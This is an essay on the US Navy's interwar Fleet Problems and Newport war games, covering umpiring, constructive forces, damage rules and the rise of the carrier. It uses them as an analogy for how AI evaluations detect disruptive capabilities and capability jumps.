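# Interwar fleet exercises as a model for detecting disruptive AI capabilities

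## What were the Fleet Problems, and why compare them with AI evaluations?

The Fleet Problems were 21 numbered exercises that the United States Navy held between 1923 and 1940. In each one, the Navy divided real ships and aircraft into opposing sides for a mock campaign at sea. It used the exercises to test its war plans, train its commanders and learn what new weapons could do. Over the same years, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played out hundreds of battles and campaigns indoors, using models, charts and written rules. The aircraft carrier and the long-range submarine were both still new, and no two fleets with large numbers of them had ever fought each other.

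People who test artificial intelligence face a similar problem. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and testers often have to act on the result before the model is widely used. The naval case is especially useful to them because historians can check what officers concluded in peacetime against the war that followed.

### A navy short of evidence

When the Navy began these exercises, it had hardly any experience of the kind of war it expected to fight. The naval historian Norman Friedman explains in *Winning a Future War* (2017) that its last conventional naval war had been against Spain in 1898, before engineers had conceived most of the ships and weapons of 1919. In the First World War it had mainly hunted submarines, often as junior partner to the British. Aircraft had seldom attacked ships in that war. Walker Mills, writing for the maritime security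 forum CIMSEC, says the Fleet Problems alone came to include more mock air attacks on ships than all the combatants of 1914–18 had made real ones.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy then agreed to limit their navies, including the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that officers cared about most. Russell (2021), in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, puts the American limits at 525,000 tons of capital ships and 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers, with a ten-year halt to battleship building. Japan's capital-ship limit was 60 percent of the American one. At the same conference, the United States agreed not to further fortify Guam and the Philippines, and Japan promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it had gained in the war.

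One provision let the United States convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, each displaced over 33,000 tons, carried more than 80 aircraft and could make 33 knots. Friedman doubts that any navy designing carriers from scratch at the time would have wanted them that large.

Budgets constrained the Navy more than the treaty did. The United States never built up to its tonnage limits before the treaty system collapsed in 1936, Russell notes, and the 1920 budget alone forced the Navy to cut 50,000 people. Naval budgets began to rise only in 1933. But peace gave the fleet time to train. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Albert Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010), the standard history of the Fleet Problems, observes that the Navy had few demanding deployments overseas and so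 spent most of its time training, and that slow promotion and low turnover let it train to a very high standard.

### War Plan Orange and the battle line

American planners expected to fight Japan. They code-named Japan "Orange" and the United States "Blue", and called their plan for the war War Plan Orange. It assumed that Japan would strike first and attack the Philippines, which was then an American possession. The American fleet would have to steam more than 5,000 nautical miles from the West Coast to reach the fighting, past the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands, most of which Japan controlled. It would then destroy or neutralize the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan, which had few natural resources and depended on seaborne trade. According to Russell, planners also feared that the public would tire of any war that lasted more than two years.

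Most officers believed that battleships would decide such a war, a belief they associated with Alfred Thayer Mahan. Mahan became professor of history at the War College in 1886 and published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* in 1890. He argued that great empires depended on control of the sea and that a navy won control by concentrating its battle fleet. He considered raiding merchant ships a poor substitute, partly because it scattered the fleet. Paul Westermeyer, in an anthology from Marine Corps University, notes that Mahan wrote before aircraft or submarines had matured, and that he thought technology changed times and distances but not the principles of strategy. An officer who held these views would tend to ask how a new weapon could help the battle line.

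Arithmetic supported the same conclusion. Officers widely accepted what is now known as Lanchester's square law, under which a fleet's fighting power rises with the square of the number of its battleships, because each side loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. If A and B are the numbers of equally good ships on the two sides, A² − B² stays constant as the battle goes on. If ten battleships meet six, roughly the treaty ratio, their strengths are 100 and 36, and in a fight to the finish the larger side wins with eight ships afloat, because 100 − 36 = 8². But if submarines, mines and aircraft put four of the ten out of action during the voyage across the Pacific, the two fleets meet as equals.

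Real battles are less neat than this sum, but it shows why officers could take aircraft and submarines very seriously and still believe that battleships would settle the war. American planners did expect Japan to wear their fleet down on its way west. Friedman similarly points out that the treaties, by limiting Japan to a smaller number of capital ships, raised the question of how it might make up the difference with weapons they did not limit, such as land-based aircraft.

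Faith in the battleship was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A dive bomber's bombs could disable a carrier but could not get through a battleship's armored deck. Torpedoes could sink a battleship, but the early torpedo bombers were so underpowered and unwieldy that the Navy seriously considered getting rid of them. Friedman notes that even in 1944 and 1945, American commanders needed large numbers of aircraft from several carriers to sink the giant Japanese battleships *Musashi* and *Yamato*.

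### Fleet Problems and Newport games

Fleet Problem I took place off Panama in February and March 1923, with 165 ships and nearly 40,000 men. A Black force attacked the Panama Canal and a Blue force defended it. Later Problems ranged over the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and stayed very large. Problem IX, best known for a carrier raid on the canal in January 1929, involved 72 percent of the Navy's battleships and 68 percent of its destroyers. Problem XVIII, in 1937, had 152 ships and 496 aircraft. By Russell's count, ten of the 21 Fleet Problems tested some aspect of War Plan Orange.

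The Fleet Problems were free-play exercises. Each commander received a mission and a force and chose his own moves. Nobody scripted the winner, although planners had to make sure that the two sides met. Umpires ruled on hits and sinkings during the exercise, and officers argued over it afterwards in an open review called the critique.

The Newport games were played indoors and needed no fuel. Arroyo's *(Race) War Games* describes a 1934 photograph of the game room, a skylit, double-height hall where colored chalk lines on a black and white tiled floor traced the ships' movements. Officers used this floor for tactical games, which dealt with a single battle. For strategic games, which could cover a whole campaign, they plotted their moves on printed charts, as a former College employee recalled in the oral history *War Gaming History*. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game",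 in which officers usually played through all or part of the war plan against Japan, according to Friedman's article for the Hoover Institution.

Two features set the Newport games apart. Students commanded both sides, so whoever played Orange was trying to beat Blue and had every reason to make moves that Blue would find hard to handle. And a rulebook had to settle everything that a gun or a ship's engine would have settled at sea. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a webinar on the College's archive, the host displayed the 1923 edition of the rules, whose 110 pages covered subjects from gunfire and mines to submarines and aircraft.

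Officers at Newport wrote and revised their war game rules using reports of how ships behaved at sea, and the fleet tried out ideas that had first come up in the games. In Friedman's account, the Navy used the games to explore what existing and planned forces might do, and the Fleet Problems helped to show what was practical.

### What an AI evaluation is, and what it shares with them

An AI evaluation can be a simple exam with an answer key or a practice environment. In a practice environment, a model might have to repair a large program or break into a computer network that the testers built. Some evaluations measure ability, while others look for tendencies, such as whether a model will deceive its user when that would help it finish a task.

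Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, who may have access to it and what safeguards it needs. Some have published policies under which certain results trigger stricter security. Governments also use evaluations to judge which risks need their attention. Errors in either direction cause harm. After a miss, where the test fails to show a capability the model has, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. After a false alarm, where the test shows a capability that does not hold up in use, people guard against very little danger or hold back something useful.

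Writers on the interwar Navy have already connected that period to AI, but for a different purpose. In the Hoover webinar, Friedman urged the Navy to fill its games with emerging technologies, probably cyber weapons and AI, as it once filled them with aircraft. Russell wants the Fleet Problems back for similar reasons. Both are thinking of officers who will have to fight with these tools. The comparison with AI evaluation concerns the people who test a new technology, and how anyone can find out what it can do while it is still changing.

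Fleet Problem I shows how awkward that is. The Navy's first carrier, the *Langley*, was still on trials in 1923, so two battleships stood in for carriers, and a single seaplane from one of them, the *Oklahoma*, represented a squadron of 15. Its simulated attack on the canal was ruled a success that trapped the defending fleet. Russell reports that some conservative officers attributed this result to the inaccuracy of the simulation and an unprepared Army defense. Their objection was reasonable, because one seaplane reaching its target is weak evidence that 15 could have taken off from a ship, found the canal together and hit it. Other officers reasonably saw the raid as a warning, and neither side could prove itself right from the exercise alone.

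The only people who know enough to write the rules also already hold a view. The Newport rulebook specified how many aircraft a ship's guns would shoot down and how many bombs it would take to stop a carrier. Each number was a forecast, and some were poor. Friedman finds that the College remained too confident in anti-aircraft fire even after experience in the fleet had shown that this confidence was misplaced. The designer of an AI evaluation makes similar choices when she picks the tasks, sets the model's tools and time limit, and defines success. If she is sure that models cannot do something, she may never write the task that would show that they can.

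An important difference is that the Navy knew its likely enemy and the ocean they would fight over before it began testing. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know who all its users will be or what they will try to do with it.

### Disruptive capabilities and capability jumps

A disruptive capability is an ability that makes existing plans, defenses or weapons much less useful, whether it arrived slowly or suddenly. A capability jump is a gain in measured ability well above what the earlier trend predicted, whether or not the gain is disruptive. People often confuse the two when they talk about "sudden" advances in technology.

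Naval aircraft are a good example of disruption without much of a jump in performance. Russell compares the Navy's first carrier aircraft of the 1920s, the Curtiss TS-1, with the F4F Wildcat, its main carrier fighter when the Second World War began. Top speed rose from 130 to 318 miles per hour and range from 465 to 900 miles. Over about 18 years, speed grew by roughly 5 percent a year and range by a little under 4 percent. Two data points can't establish that progress was smooth, but these gains can be explained without a sudden leap.

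The effect on naval war was far more abrupt, because it depended on whether aircraft had passed certain thresholds. A bomber that cannot quite lift a heavy torpedo, or that flies too clumsily to survive its attack, is a nuisance to a battle fleet, but enough bombers that are somewhat better can sink the fleet. Friedman writes that by the 1930s the question inside the Navy was when, no longer whether, aircraft would supersede the battleship. Yet the battleship was still the core of the fleet in 1941, and by 1943 the carrier had replaced it.

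Some of that abruptness came from events rather than from the aircraft. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor suddenly removed the American battle line, and Japan then held back its own battleships until 1944. Friedman thinks a carrier war was "by no means inevitable". Judging the interwar exercises by what happened in the war therefore calls for caution, because a different opening might have made the battleship's supporters look much wiser.

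The closest thing to a jump in the naval record was an improvement in carriers. The *Langley* could carry at most 36 aircraft, at 15.5 knots. When the two converted battlecruisers joined the fleet, largely because of a treaty clause, the Navy had carriers with more than twice the aircraft and twice the speed. But one earlier carrier barely establishes a trend, so it is hard to say whether the new ships broke from one. Testers face the same difficulty when they have few earlier results to compare with a new model's score.

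AI models can show the same two patterns. One model's score on a test of crossword clues might jump from 20 to 60 percent without affecting anyone's plans. Another might gain a few points every few months at finding flaws in software, always on trend, until it finds them faster than defenders can repair them. To catch the first kind of change, testers need to repeat the same measurement over time and look for a departure from the trend. The second kind may never depart from the trend, so testers have to check the new ability against the plans and defenses that people currently rely on, preferably with a capable opponent trying to make those defenses fail.

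## How did a Fleet Problem turn events at sea into a verdict?

The ships, the weather and the commanders' decisions in a Fleet Problem were real, but the two sides never fired live shells at each other, so umpires had to decide what each shell, bomb and torpedo would have done. The Navy's conclusions therefore mixed what officers had observed, such as a convoy's speed, with what umpires had ruled, such as which ships counted as sunk.

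The Army and Navy also held joint exercises, sometimes just before or after a Fleet Problem and with many of the same ships. Their procedure was similar, and the interwar *Regulations, Maneuver Rules, and Umpire Instructions for Joint Army and Navy Exercises* set it out in detail. The umpires used the fleet's own instructions to judge damage to ships.

### The scenario and the orders

Planners first wrote a "general situation", which contained what both sides knew. Each side then received its own "special situation", which described its own forces in full, what it might plausibly have learned about the enemy, and what it had to do. Each commander wrote an estimate of the situation and a plan, and the umpires received copies before the exercise began.

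The planners could settle much of an exercise before anyone sailed by deciding what a commander would know. In *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, the Joint Board, a committee of senior Army and Navy officers, told the Black defenders that a Blue fleet with about 40,000 troops had left the West Coast on the morning of February 1, probably to recapture Oahu. When the exercise began at 5 a.m. on February 6, every Blue ship had to be more than 500 miles from Pearl Harbor, and every Black force within 400. The defenders did not know where Blue would strike or with what, but they knew that an attack was coming and roughly when, which a real garrison might not.

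The scenario also determined how much of a war each exercise covered. A mock campaign that ended within weeks could hardly show what a fleet would run short of in its second year of war. The historian Craig Felker, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, argues that the exercises concentrated on winning control of the sea in battle, and that this kept officers from understanding the supplies a long war would need.

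### Making sure the fleets met

Free play carried the risk that the main fleets would never meet, as happened in Problem V in March 1925. The Black fleet had to occupy an anchorage at Guadalupe Island, off Mexico, while a weaker Blue fleet opposed it. *Flattops in the War Games* (MacDonald, 1962) describes how the carrier *Langley* sent out scouts every day, up to ten at a time, on flights of 30 minutes to two hours. None of them found Blue. Several Blue submarines found Black on March 10 and attacked, and Black's escorts "sank" them. The Chief Observer ended the exercise at 5:08 the next morning, 22 minutes before *Langley*'s pilots were due to take off to look over the anchorage.

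Admiral Robert Coontz, who commanded the United States Fleet, still found the result interesting, because it showed that "fleets might pass each other unawares". The exercise had taught the Navy something about war in the Pacific, but it was expensive and gave thousands of men no battle to practice, so planners started Problems VI and VII with the two fleets close together.

An exercise that starts the fleets near each other leaves out most of the search, because the area to be searched grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. If scouts lose sight of a fleet steaming at 10 knots in an unknown direction, six hours later it could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of the last sighting, an area of about 11,300 square nautical miles. After 24 hours the radius is 240 nautical miles and the area is about 181,000 square nautical miles, 16 times as large.

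Problem VI, in February 1926, lasted only 64 hours and took place in a small area off Panama that stood in for Manila. Blue had to bring convoys through to a besieged garrison, and Black had to attack them. Officers could learn how escorts should protect a convoy under attack, and for the first time they placed a carrier inside a circular defensive formation. But because the two sides started close together, the exercise could not show how often an attacker would have found the convoy. The close start could also make slow submarines and short-ranged aircraft look more effective than they would be in war, since they might never have reached a battle that began with a search.

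The planners' maps added another distortion. StrategyPage explains that the planners used "constructive geography", rotating and relabeling waters in the Caribbean or around Hawaii to represent the western Pacific. A relabeled chart could reproduce the distances between islands, but not the engine wear from a 5,000-mile voyage, because the ships had come from a nearby American base.

### Forces that existed on paper

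Planners who lacked a ship or a squadron could add an imaginary one, called a constructive force. Four destroyers might count as twenty, for example, according to a review of Nofi's book on the history blog The Tides of History. *Langley* and her aircraft often represented much larger carriers. This let the Navy rehearse with weapons it could not yet afford or had not finished building.

Problem IV, in early 1924, relied more heavily on constructive, or imaginary, forces than any other Fleet Problem. Blue, based in Panama, had to land troops on Puerto Rico, which represented Okinawa. Nearly 10 percent of Blue's ships and almost 70 percent of Black's forces were constructive. Black's aircraft attacked repeatedly but failed to stop the landing. The exercise gave the Marines solid evidence about their new landing craft and amphibious tank, because real men had to get real equipment onto a beach.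 But it was weak evidence that a landing could succeed against a determined defense, since most of the defense was imaginary. Vice Admiral Newton McCully argued that planners should keep constructive forces "to a minimum", and later Fleet Problems relied on them less.

A stand-in can make the force it represents seem more or less capable than it is. One aircraft that represents a squadron is harder to spot than the squadron would be, and its pilot does not have to form up with other planes or hold formation in cloud. But four destroyers that count as twenty can search only four patches of sea. Just before Problem VII, in a joint exercise at the Panama Canal, single planes standing in for larger forces twice attacked the Miraflores Locks. MacDonald notes that this did not count as an effective test.

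Defenders also had to know what a stand-in represented. In 1929 one amphibian aircraft stood in for *Langley*'s 24 planes in an attack on the Atlantic side of the canal. According to MacDonald, the Blue commander had neglected to tell either the Army or the air station at Coco Solo about the substitution. The plane met no opposition, but this is little evidence of how much opposition 24 planes would have met.

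By 1932 the Joint Board was stricter about aircraft and forbade both sides to use simulated ones. It still let Blue use simulated, or "constructive", troops, because real ones cost too much and the Navy had too few transports. Sailors landed signal flags that represented battalions, and flag bearers walked inland to show umpires where each unit would have been. But the exercise could not test whether Blue could supply the army it had landed, because the simulated battalions used no food or ammunition.

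### Searchlights and umpires

By day, a ship in a joint exercise "fired" by turning a searchlight on its target and holding it there for as long as its guns would have been firing. Crews were supposed to do this only at ranges where real guns could have done damage. The searchlight showed everyone who was firing at whom, but not whether the shells would have hit. Ships could also fire blanks. Torpedoes were harder to represent, and The Tides of History notes that umpires struggled to judge them until the Navy introduced dummy torpedoes.

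Umpires had to fill that gap. For the Hawaiian exercise of 1932, the Joint Board called for one Army and one Navy officer as chief umpires, a senior umpire for each side, and an umpire aboard every ship. The regulations use a bombardment to show how they were to work together. Black's commander told his senior umpire what he meant to fire at and when. The senior umpire told the chief umpires, who told Blue's senior umpire, who told the umpire with the shore defenses. The shore umpire reported the defenders' response back up the chain, and the chief umpires decided the result.

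This suited a long bombardment, but aircraft could be on their way home before the first messages arrived. Umpires on the spot could make a local ruling and report it afterwards, though they then often had to judge from what one side could see.

Umpires also controlled what the commanders learned. They could tell a commander only what he could have learned in war, and never anything his own scouts should have discovered. Neither side was allowed to decode the umpires' radio messages or use them to locate the ship that sent them. Without these rules, the umpires would have given away the enemy's position.

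Not all the umpires were independent. In 1932 the officer who commanded Blue also chose the umpires aboard Blue's ships. This was practical, but it meant an umpire might have to choose between ruling honestly and sparing his own commander embarrassment. Perhaps for that reason, the Board let only the chief umpires or Blue's senior umpire rule a vessel sunk.

Even a senior umpire had a motive to keep ships in play. Ruling a ship sunk early in the week ended the training of a crew that had burned fuel to get there. In 1929, umpires ruled the carrier *Lexington* merely damaged because her loss would have spoiled the rest of the exercise. In the same exercise, gunfire from the carrier *Saratoga* "sank" the Blue cruiser *Detroit*. *Saratoga*'s escort was actually running low on fuel, so *Detroit* rejoined the exercise on the other side as a replacement. The Naval History and Heritage Command records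 that she kept reporting to the Blue commander, in clear violation of the rules.

The Tides of History finds that cheating was surprisingly rare, while StrategyPage finds that officers were often creative in bending the rules. Both reviews draw on Nofi, but they may define cheating differently. A trick could be more useful than a fair fight if the enemy might use it too. In Problem III, in January 1924, Thomas Hederman, a young officer from the Black side, boarded the battleship *New York* disguised as a sailor and hid overnight. He talked his way into a magazine and pretended to blow it up as the ship passed through the narrowest part of the Panama Canal. Umpires had to guess the effect of the explosion, but Hederman had actually reached the magazine. They ruled that the wreck had blocked the canal and that Blue had lost.

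### How a damage rule decides a finding

Umpires who saw everything would still have needed to know what share of bombs would hit and how many hits would put a ship out of action. The Navy understood the mathematics of battleship gunnery well but had much less information about aircraft and submarines. StrategyPage describes advocates of both arguing fiercely for higher chances of a hit and greater damage.

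The rulebook's damage figures could determine whether a report described an air raid as a crippling blow or a failed attack. Suppose that 70 aircraft reach an enemy fleet, each drops one bomb, and the rulebook gives them 10 percent hits, for a total of 7. If the rulebook requires 3 hits to disable a ship, the raid can disable two ships. If it requires 10, the same raid disables none.

The hit rate matters just as much. If it rises to 20 percent, the 14 hits can disable four ships under the first rule and one under the second. The spread of hits also matters, because seven bombs that hit seven different ships disable none of them under either rule.

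Real tests could narrow the range. According to *Direct Hits*, a Time article from the period, airmen who were not under fire dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet on the old battleship *Iowa* while she steamed under radio control, and hit her twice. In British tests on the *Agamemnon*, all 114 bombs dropped from 5,000 feet and above missed. The article's explanation is that a bomb takes 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet, and in that time a ship at 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet.

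At the 2.5 percent hit rate from the *Iowa* test, the invented raid would score fewer than two hits and disable nothing under either rule. An officer in the 1920s who gave bombers a low score had evidence for it. But the tests measured only the aircraft, bombsights and methods of their day. If bombing improved and the rule stayed the same, every later exercise would repeat the old result and appear to confirm it.

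The best protection was to keep the observation separate from the ruling. If the damage table later proved wrong, anyone could apply a better one to the observation that "seventy aircraft reached the fleet unopposed," but not to the ruling that "the raid failed."

### The critique and the written reports

When an exercise ended, the commanders and their staffs met for the critique. In joint exercises, the chief umpires presided. They summarized what had happened and led a discussion that ended with a statement of lessons. Russell puts attendance in 1925 at 800 officers, including the commanders of individual ships and battalions. Each side explained its choices to the whole group. Officers who had seen only part of the exercise could find out where the enemy had been and correct one another's accounts.

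The critique was less useful when a dispute depended on data that nobody had. The 1925 discussions lasted five days and also covered a joint Army and Navy exercise in Hawaii that had followed Problem V. The two services agreed that Hawaii needed a larger garrison and more airfields, but they disagreed about how well land-based aircraft would do against a fleet. Nobody had measured the aircraft's hit rate, so even frank discussion could not settle the question. Army pilots thought highly of their ability to find and sink ships, and the war later proved them overconfident.

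For Problem VII, in March 1927, officers at Newport played the scenario on the game floor while the fleet ran it at sea in the Caribbean. The fleet held a first review on the spot. Several weeks later Admiral Charles Hughes led a formal review at Newport, which drew lessons from both versions. When two runs of a scenario end differently, reviewers can ask whether the cause was luck, a commander's decision or a rule. Agreement between the two runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the College wrote its rules partly from fleet reports, so both versions could share a mistake.

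The timing of the reviews also mattered. One lesson StrategyPage takes from Nofi is to hold the critique immediately, before the participants move on to new jobs. Problem VII had both a quick review, while memories were fresh, and a slower one with more evidence.

Reviewers also had to decide which events counted. On the last day of Problem VII, 25 land-based Black aircraft surprised the Blue convoy. *Langley* had ended its protective patrol over the ships hours earlier. MacDonald reports that the exercise was officially over when the attackers arrived, and that observers still considered the attack a success. They were probably right to take the warning seriously, but Blue could fairly have asked whether it would have ended the patrol in a war with no scheduled end.

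After a joint exercise, the chief umpires and the commanders on each side all wrote reports, so Washington could compare several versions of the same events. Many of the most dependable findings did not rely on damage rules, such as how many bombs it took to sink a battleship. After the winter maneuvers of 1924, *Time* reported, Coontz complained that slow auxiliary ships held the whole fleet below 10 knots. In Problem V, *Langley* launched ten planes in 13 minutes, while the battleship *Wyoming* could not launch hers because she had no catapult. The fleet's commander then recommended that the Navy finish *Lexington* and *Saratoga* quickly, develop tougher aircraft with longer range, and improve its catapults.

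### Revising the rules

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, reports from the Fleet Problems went to the War College and to Navy headquarters in Washington, which used them to set priorities for research and spending. The fleet's damage rules changed too. Schofield's *U.S. Fleet* (1931), an edition of the umpire instructions, is dated October 27, a little over three months before the exercise in Hawaii.

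For joint exercises, the officers who revised the rules had to consider earlier rules and the comments of senior commanders and umpires. Their stated aim was to make damage in the exercises match damage in war as closely as possible. The chief umpires could also change the rules. This worked well for flaws that people could see, such as the fleets' failure to meet in Problem V and the number of imaginary ships in Problem IV.

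A mistaken damage rule was much harder to notice. If the rulebook made bombs nearly harmless, commanders would see bombs do almost nothing during the exercise, and few would have reason to complain afterwards. Their comments would then help keep the rule in place for the following year. Another exercise under the same rulebook could not expose the mistake, but a test like the one on *Iowa* could, because the bombs hit or missed her regardless of what the watching officers thought of aircraft.

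## What could a game at Newport show that ships at sea could not?

In his history for the Naval History and Heritage Command, Friedman argues that the Newport games were the Navy's laboratory in a way that exercises at sea could not be. He credits them with an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the change from a battleship navy to the carrier fleet that won the Pacific war.

Earlier historians had mostly treated the games as a teaching method. Friedman read all the surviving games of the College's senior course and looked for their influence on ship designs and war plans. Until 1934 the College belonged to the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, which directed the fleet, and officers in effect had to attend the College before joining that office's War Plans Division. The people who wrote the plan for a war with Japan had therefore already played out that war in games at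 the College, often from both sides.

### Whole campaigns and a free enemy

A Fleet Problem usually built up to one battle between the main fleets. A campaign game at Newport could start with the American fleet leaving Hawaii and follow it past the Japanese-held islands, with every loss carried forward to the next fight. Players found they had to fight through a series of smaller battles against aircraft and submarines before they met the Japanese battleships.

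In the Hoover Institution's webinar, Friedman contrasted Newport's two-sided games with British ones and, he suspected, Japanese ones, in which officers rehearsed their own plan and then asked what might go wrong. At Newport, the students who commanded Orange were free to choose their tactics, and they often chose risky night torpedo attacks to make up for having the weaker fleet. Some people later attributed such attacks to the Japanese character, but these students were American. The Navy could not try the attacks at full scale because it feared fatal collisions in the dark.

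Students' freedom in the game did not make up for poor intelligence, however. The Americans believed that the Japanese battleship *Nagato* had a top speed of 23 knots, when it was actually 26.5. The College's tables used the lower figure, so even a student who handled her cleverly was playing with a slower ship than the real one.

The games were also easier to keep secret. The Japanese listened to the fleet's radio traffic during the Fleet Problems and sometimes worked out parts of the American war plan from it. Secrecy helped at home too. After a game in 1931, Captain Wilbur van Auken, who ran the College's research department, wrote that the United States should plan to fight Japan with Britain as an ally. Most Americans strongly opposed any peacetime alliance, but van Auken's paper circulated through the College and the War Plans Division, and Friedman finds no sign that it did him any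 harm.

Finally, players could use ships that did not exist. The 1923 rules described four classes of carrier, including passenger liners with flight decks added for the duration of a war. Students had been using large carriers in games for years before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service in late 1927. This freedom could also mislead, since the flight-deck cruiser, a hybrid that the Navy never built, did well in the games too.

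### How the College made its rules

Admiral William Sims, who returned to the College as president in 1919, wanted games detailed enough to compare real fleets. Before 1914 the rulebook had only about 20 small pages. The games under Sims measured damage in penetrating hits from a 14-inch shell. A large carrier had a "life" of twelve such hits, and a converted merchant ship had four and a half.

In a tactical game, each move stood for three minutes of battle. Players wrote their moves on forms, and the staff moved the models, measured the ranges and read the damage from tables. Damage took effect at the end of the move, and because it always accumulated gradually, no ship could blow up from one lucky hit. Screens hid the enemy until lookouts could have seen them, and messages arrived as slowly as real ones, which radio operators had to encode and decode. All this meant that three minutes of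 battle could take far longer to play.

The College issued a revised rulebook each June. Its staff drew on the fleet's exercise reports, letters from the Navy's technical bureaus, and complaints students raised in the review after each game. For heavy guns, they could start from gunnery practice and First World War hit rates, but they had little comparable data for aircraft. Ernest King, who headed the Bureau of Aeronautics, reminded them in 1935 that aircraft were the only naval weapon not yet really tested in war, so the rules partly reflected opinion.

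From 1926 the rules used the performance of actual American aircraft, and gave the same aircraft to Japan because nobody knew much about the Japanese ones. The appendix on aircraft rules in Friedman's book shows how far some of the other figures moved:

| Subject of the rule | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time between landings on a carrier by day | 2 minutes (1923) | 30 seconds (1933) |
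| Chance of wrecking a plane on landing by day | 5 percent (1923) | 1 percent (1933) |
| Chance that a dive bomber hits a large ship | 80 percent, from a low dive (1929) | 16 percent (1937) |
| Time for a crew to patch a flight deck after one 1,000-pound bomb | 20 days (1928) | 12 hours (1937) |

The College lowered its hit rates for dive bombing as evidence came in. A dive bomber dives at the ship and releases its bomb at low altitude, which makes it much more accurate than a plane bombing from level flight. In the fleet's target practice from 1929 to 1933, dive bombers hit large targets with 37.5 percent of their bombs. The College allowed them 40 percent in 1933. In 1936 it cut the practice results by a quarter to allow for the confusion of war, which left 28 percent. Friedman considers even the 1937 figures rather optimistic. But the College had correctly treated dive bombing in its rules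 as a serious threat to moving ships years before anyone tried it in a naval battle.

### Aircraft from a few years ahead

Some of the optimism in the rules was deliberate. Officers in the fleet knew the faults of existing aircraft well. The College reduced some of those faults in the game so that players could see what aircraft might do after a few more years of progress.

Friedman does not list the figures that the College relaxed for this reason, but the landing rule had that effect, intended or not. The 1923 rulebook let a carrier land a plane every two minutes. In December 1925 *Langley* needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten planes, or three and a half minutes each, and her officers considered this excellent. For more than two years, players had used carriers that recovered planes faster than the Navy's only real one. By August 1926 *Langley* had cut the time to 90 seconds, which made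 the rule too pessimistic.

The 1923 rules were also well ahead of their time in the size of the air group. They gave a large carrier 72 planes on her flight deck and in her hangar, and 36 more in pieces in the hold. *Langley* began her career with eight. The 1923 figure was a good forecast, since *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each carried more than 80.

Many officers in the fleet disliked the games, finding them, in Friedman's words, "rather artificial, even rigged in favor of impractical technology". They had a point, because a game that assumes a better airplane can only show what would follow if somebody built one, not that anyone will. Officers who repeated the result without the assumption would have greatly overstated what the game had shown.

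Some of the College's assumptions failed. The 1928 rules assumed that three-quarters of air-dropped torpedoes would run properly when aimed straight ahead. The College cut this to 60 percent in 1931, but at Midway in 1942 American torpedo bombers still did far worse than anyone had imagined. Other rules put aircraft at a disadvantage. At the request of naval aviators, the College kept the penalties for mechanical breakdown severe, partly to discourage players from flying their planes too hard.

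Friedman thinks that experienced officers' own judgment of familiar ships and guns was probably more accurate than the games. Their experience was a poorer guide to aircraft, which changed so quickly that what an officer had learned on his last tour at sea might already be out of date. Playing under a relaxed rule at least made him think about the aircraft he would have in the next war.

An AI tester could use the same method. If a model fails a long task because it cannot do one step, the tester can do that step for it and see how much of the rest it completes. The result would be evidence about what a somewhat better model might do, but it would be a mistake to report it as something the present model can do unaided.

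### From the game floor to *Langley*'s deck

Early in 1924, students at Newport played a war game over a Blue convoy carrying oil and other supplies from Guam to the Philippines. Each side had one carrier. Blue also had 50 fighters aboard its tankers and 12 aboard its battleships. These fighters could take off from short platforms but could land and refuel only on the carrier.

On the second day, Orange's bombers attacked the Blue carrier for the third time and found 41 fighters overhead. The fighters drove off the attack, but many were running out of fuel, and the carrier could not land them fast enough, so 17 had to come down in the sea. Landing 41 planes takes 80 minutes from the first touchdown to the last if one lands every two minutes, but only 20 if one lands every 30 seconds.

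Blue won the air battle anyway. Its planes dropped 66 bombs on the Orange carrier and hit her with eight, wrecking her flight deck and leaving the Orange planes in the air with nowhere to land either. Captain Harris Laning, who ran the College's tactics department, praised the Blue air commander, almost certainly Captain Joseph Reeves, for saving his planes by constantly refueling them.

Reeves succeeded Laning as head of tactics and then took the short course that qualified a non-pilot to command an air unit. In September 1925 he took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft, which mostly meant *Langley*'s. He sent his pilots a questionnaire, the "Thousand and One Questions", asking them, among other things, how many planes the ship could support. That November he told them he would raise the number from eight to 14, and later higher.

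The main obstacle was that *Langley*'s crew had usually lowered each plane to the hangar below deck before the next one could land. Reeves had them push each plane to the front of the flight deck instead and park it behind a wire barrier. Arresting gear stopped the next plane short of the barrier. When all the planes were down, the crew rolled them to the back of the deck, ready to take off again.

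*Langley* had its barrier by June 1926. Two months later, landings were down to 90 seconds and Reeves expected to double the ship's air group to 28 planes. A photograph from March 1930 shows 24 planes on its deck. The pilots had resented a non-pilot telling them to take more risks, and they were right about the danger. A plane that missed the arresting gear no longer had an empty deck in front of it, and fatal accidents continued on American carriers well into the jet age.

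The Navy kept the deck park because it let each ship carry more planes. Other navies generally set a carrier's capacity by what would fit in the hangar. At Midway, in June 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

Friedman infers the link between the game and the deck park, since no record survives of what Reeves thought about the 1924 battle. Anyone timing landings on *Langley* could also have seen that they were slow. But with eight planes aboard, slow landings were a nuisance, and it took a battle with dozens of planes in the air to show that a fleet could lose its fighters because of them. The game could not show whether a barrier would work, because testing one required a real ship and pilots willing to land on her.

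### Why carriers broke the arithmetic of gunnery

The calculations officers used for battleships also did not work for carriers. Under the square law, if ten battleships fight seven equal ones to the finish, the ten win with about seven left, since 100 − 49 is a little over 7². The law assumes that both fleets keep firing and lose strength gradually, so the weaker side always has time to do some damage but cannot overcome the difference in numbers.

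A carrier delivers much of its striking power at once, when its planes arrive together, but it can withstand very little damage. Under the 1923 rules, two 100-pound bombs were enough to wreck a flight deck, which made the ship useless as a carrier even if it had most of its twelve "lives" left.

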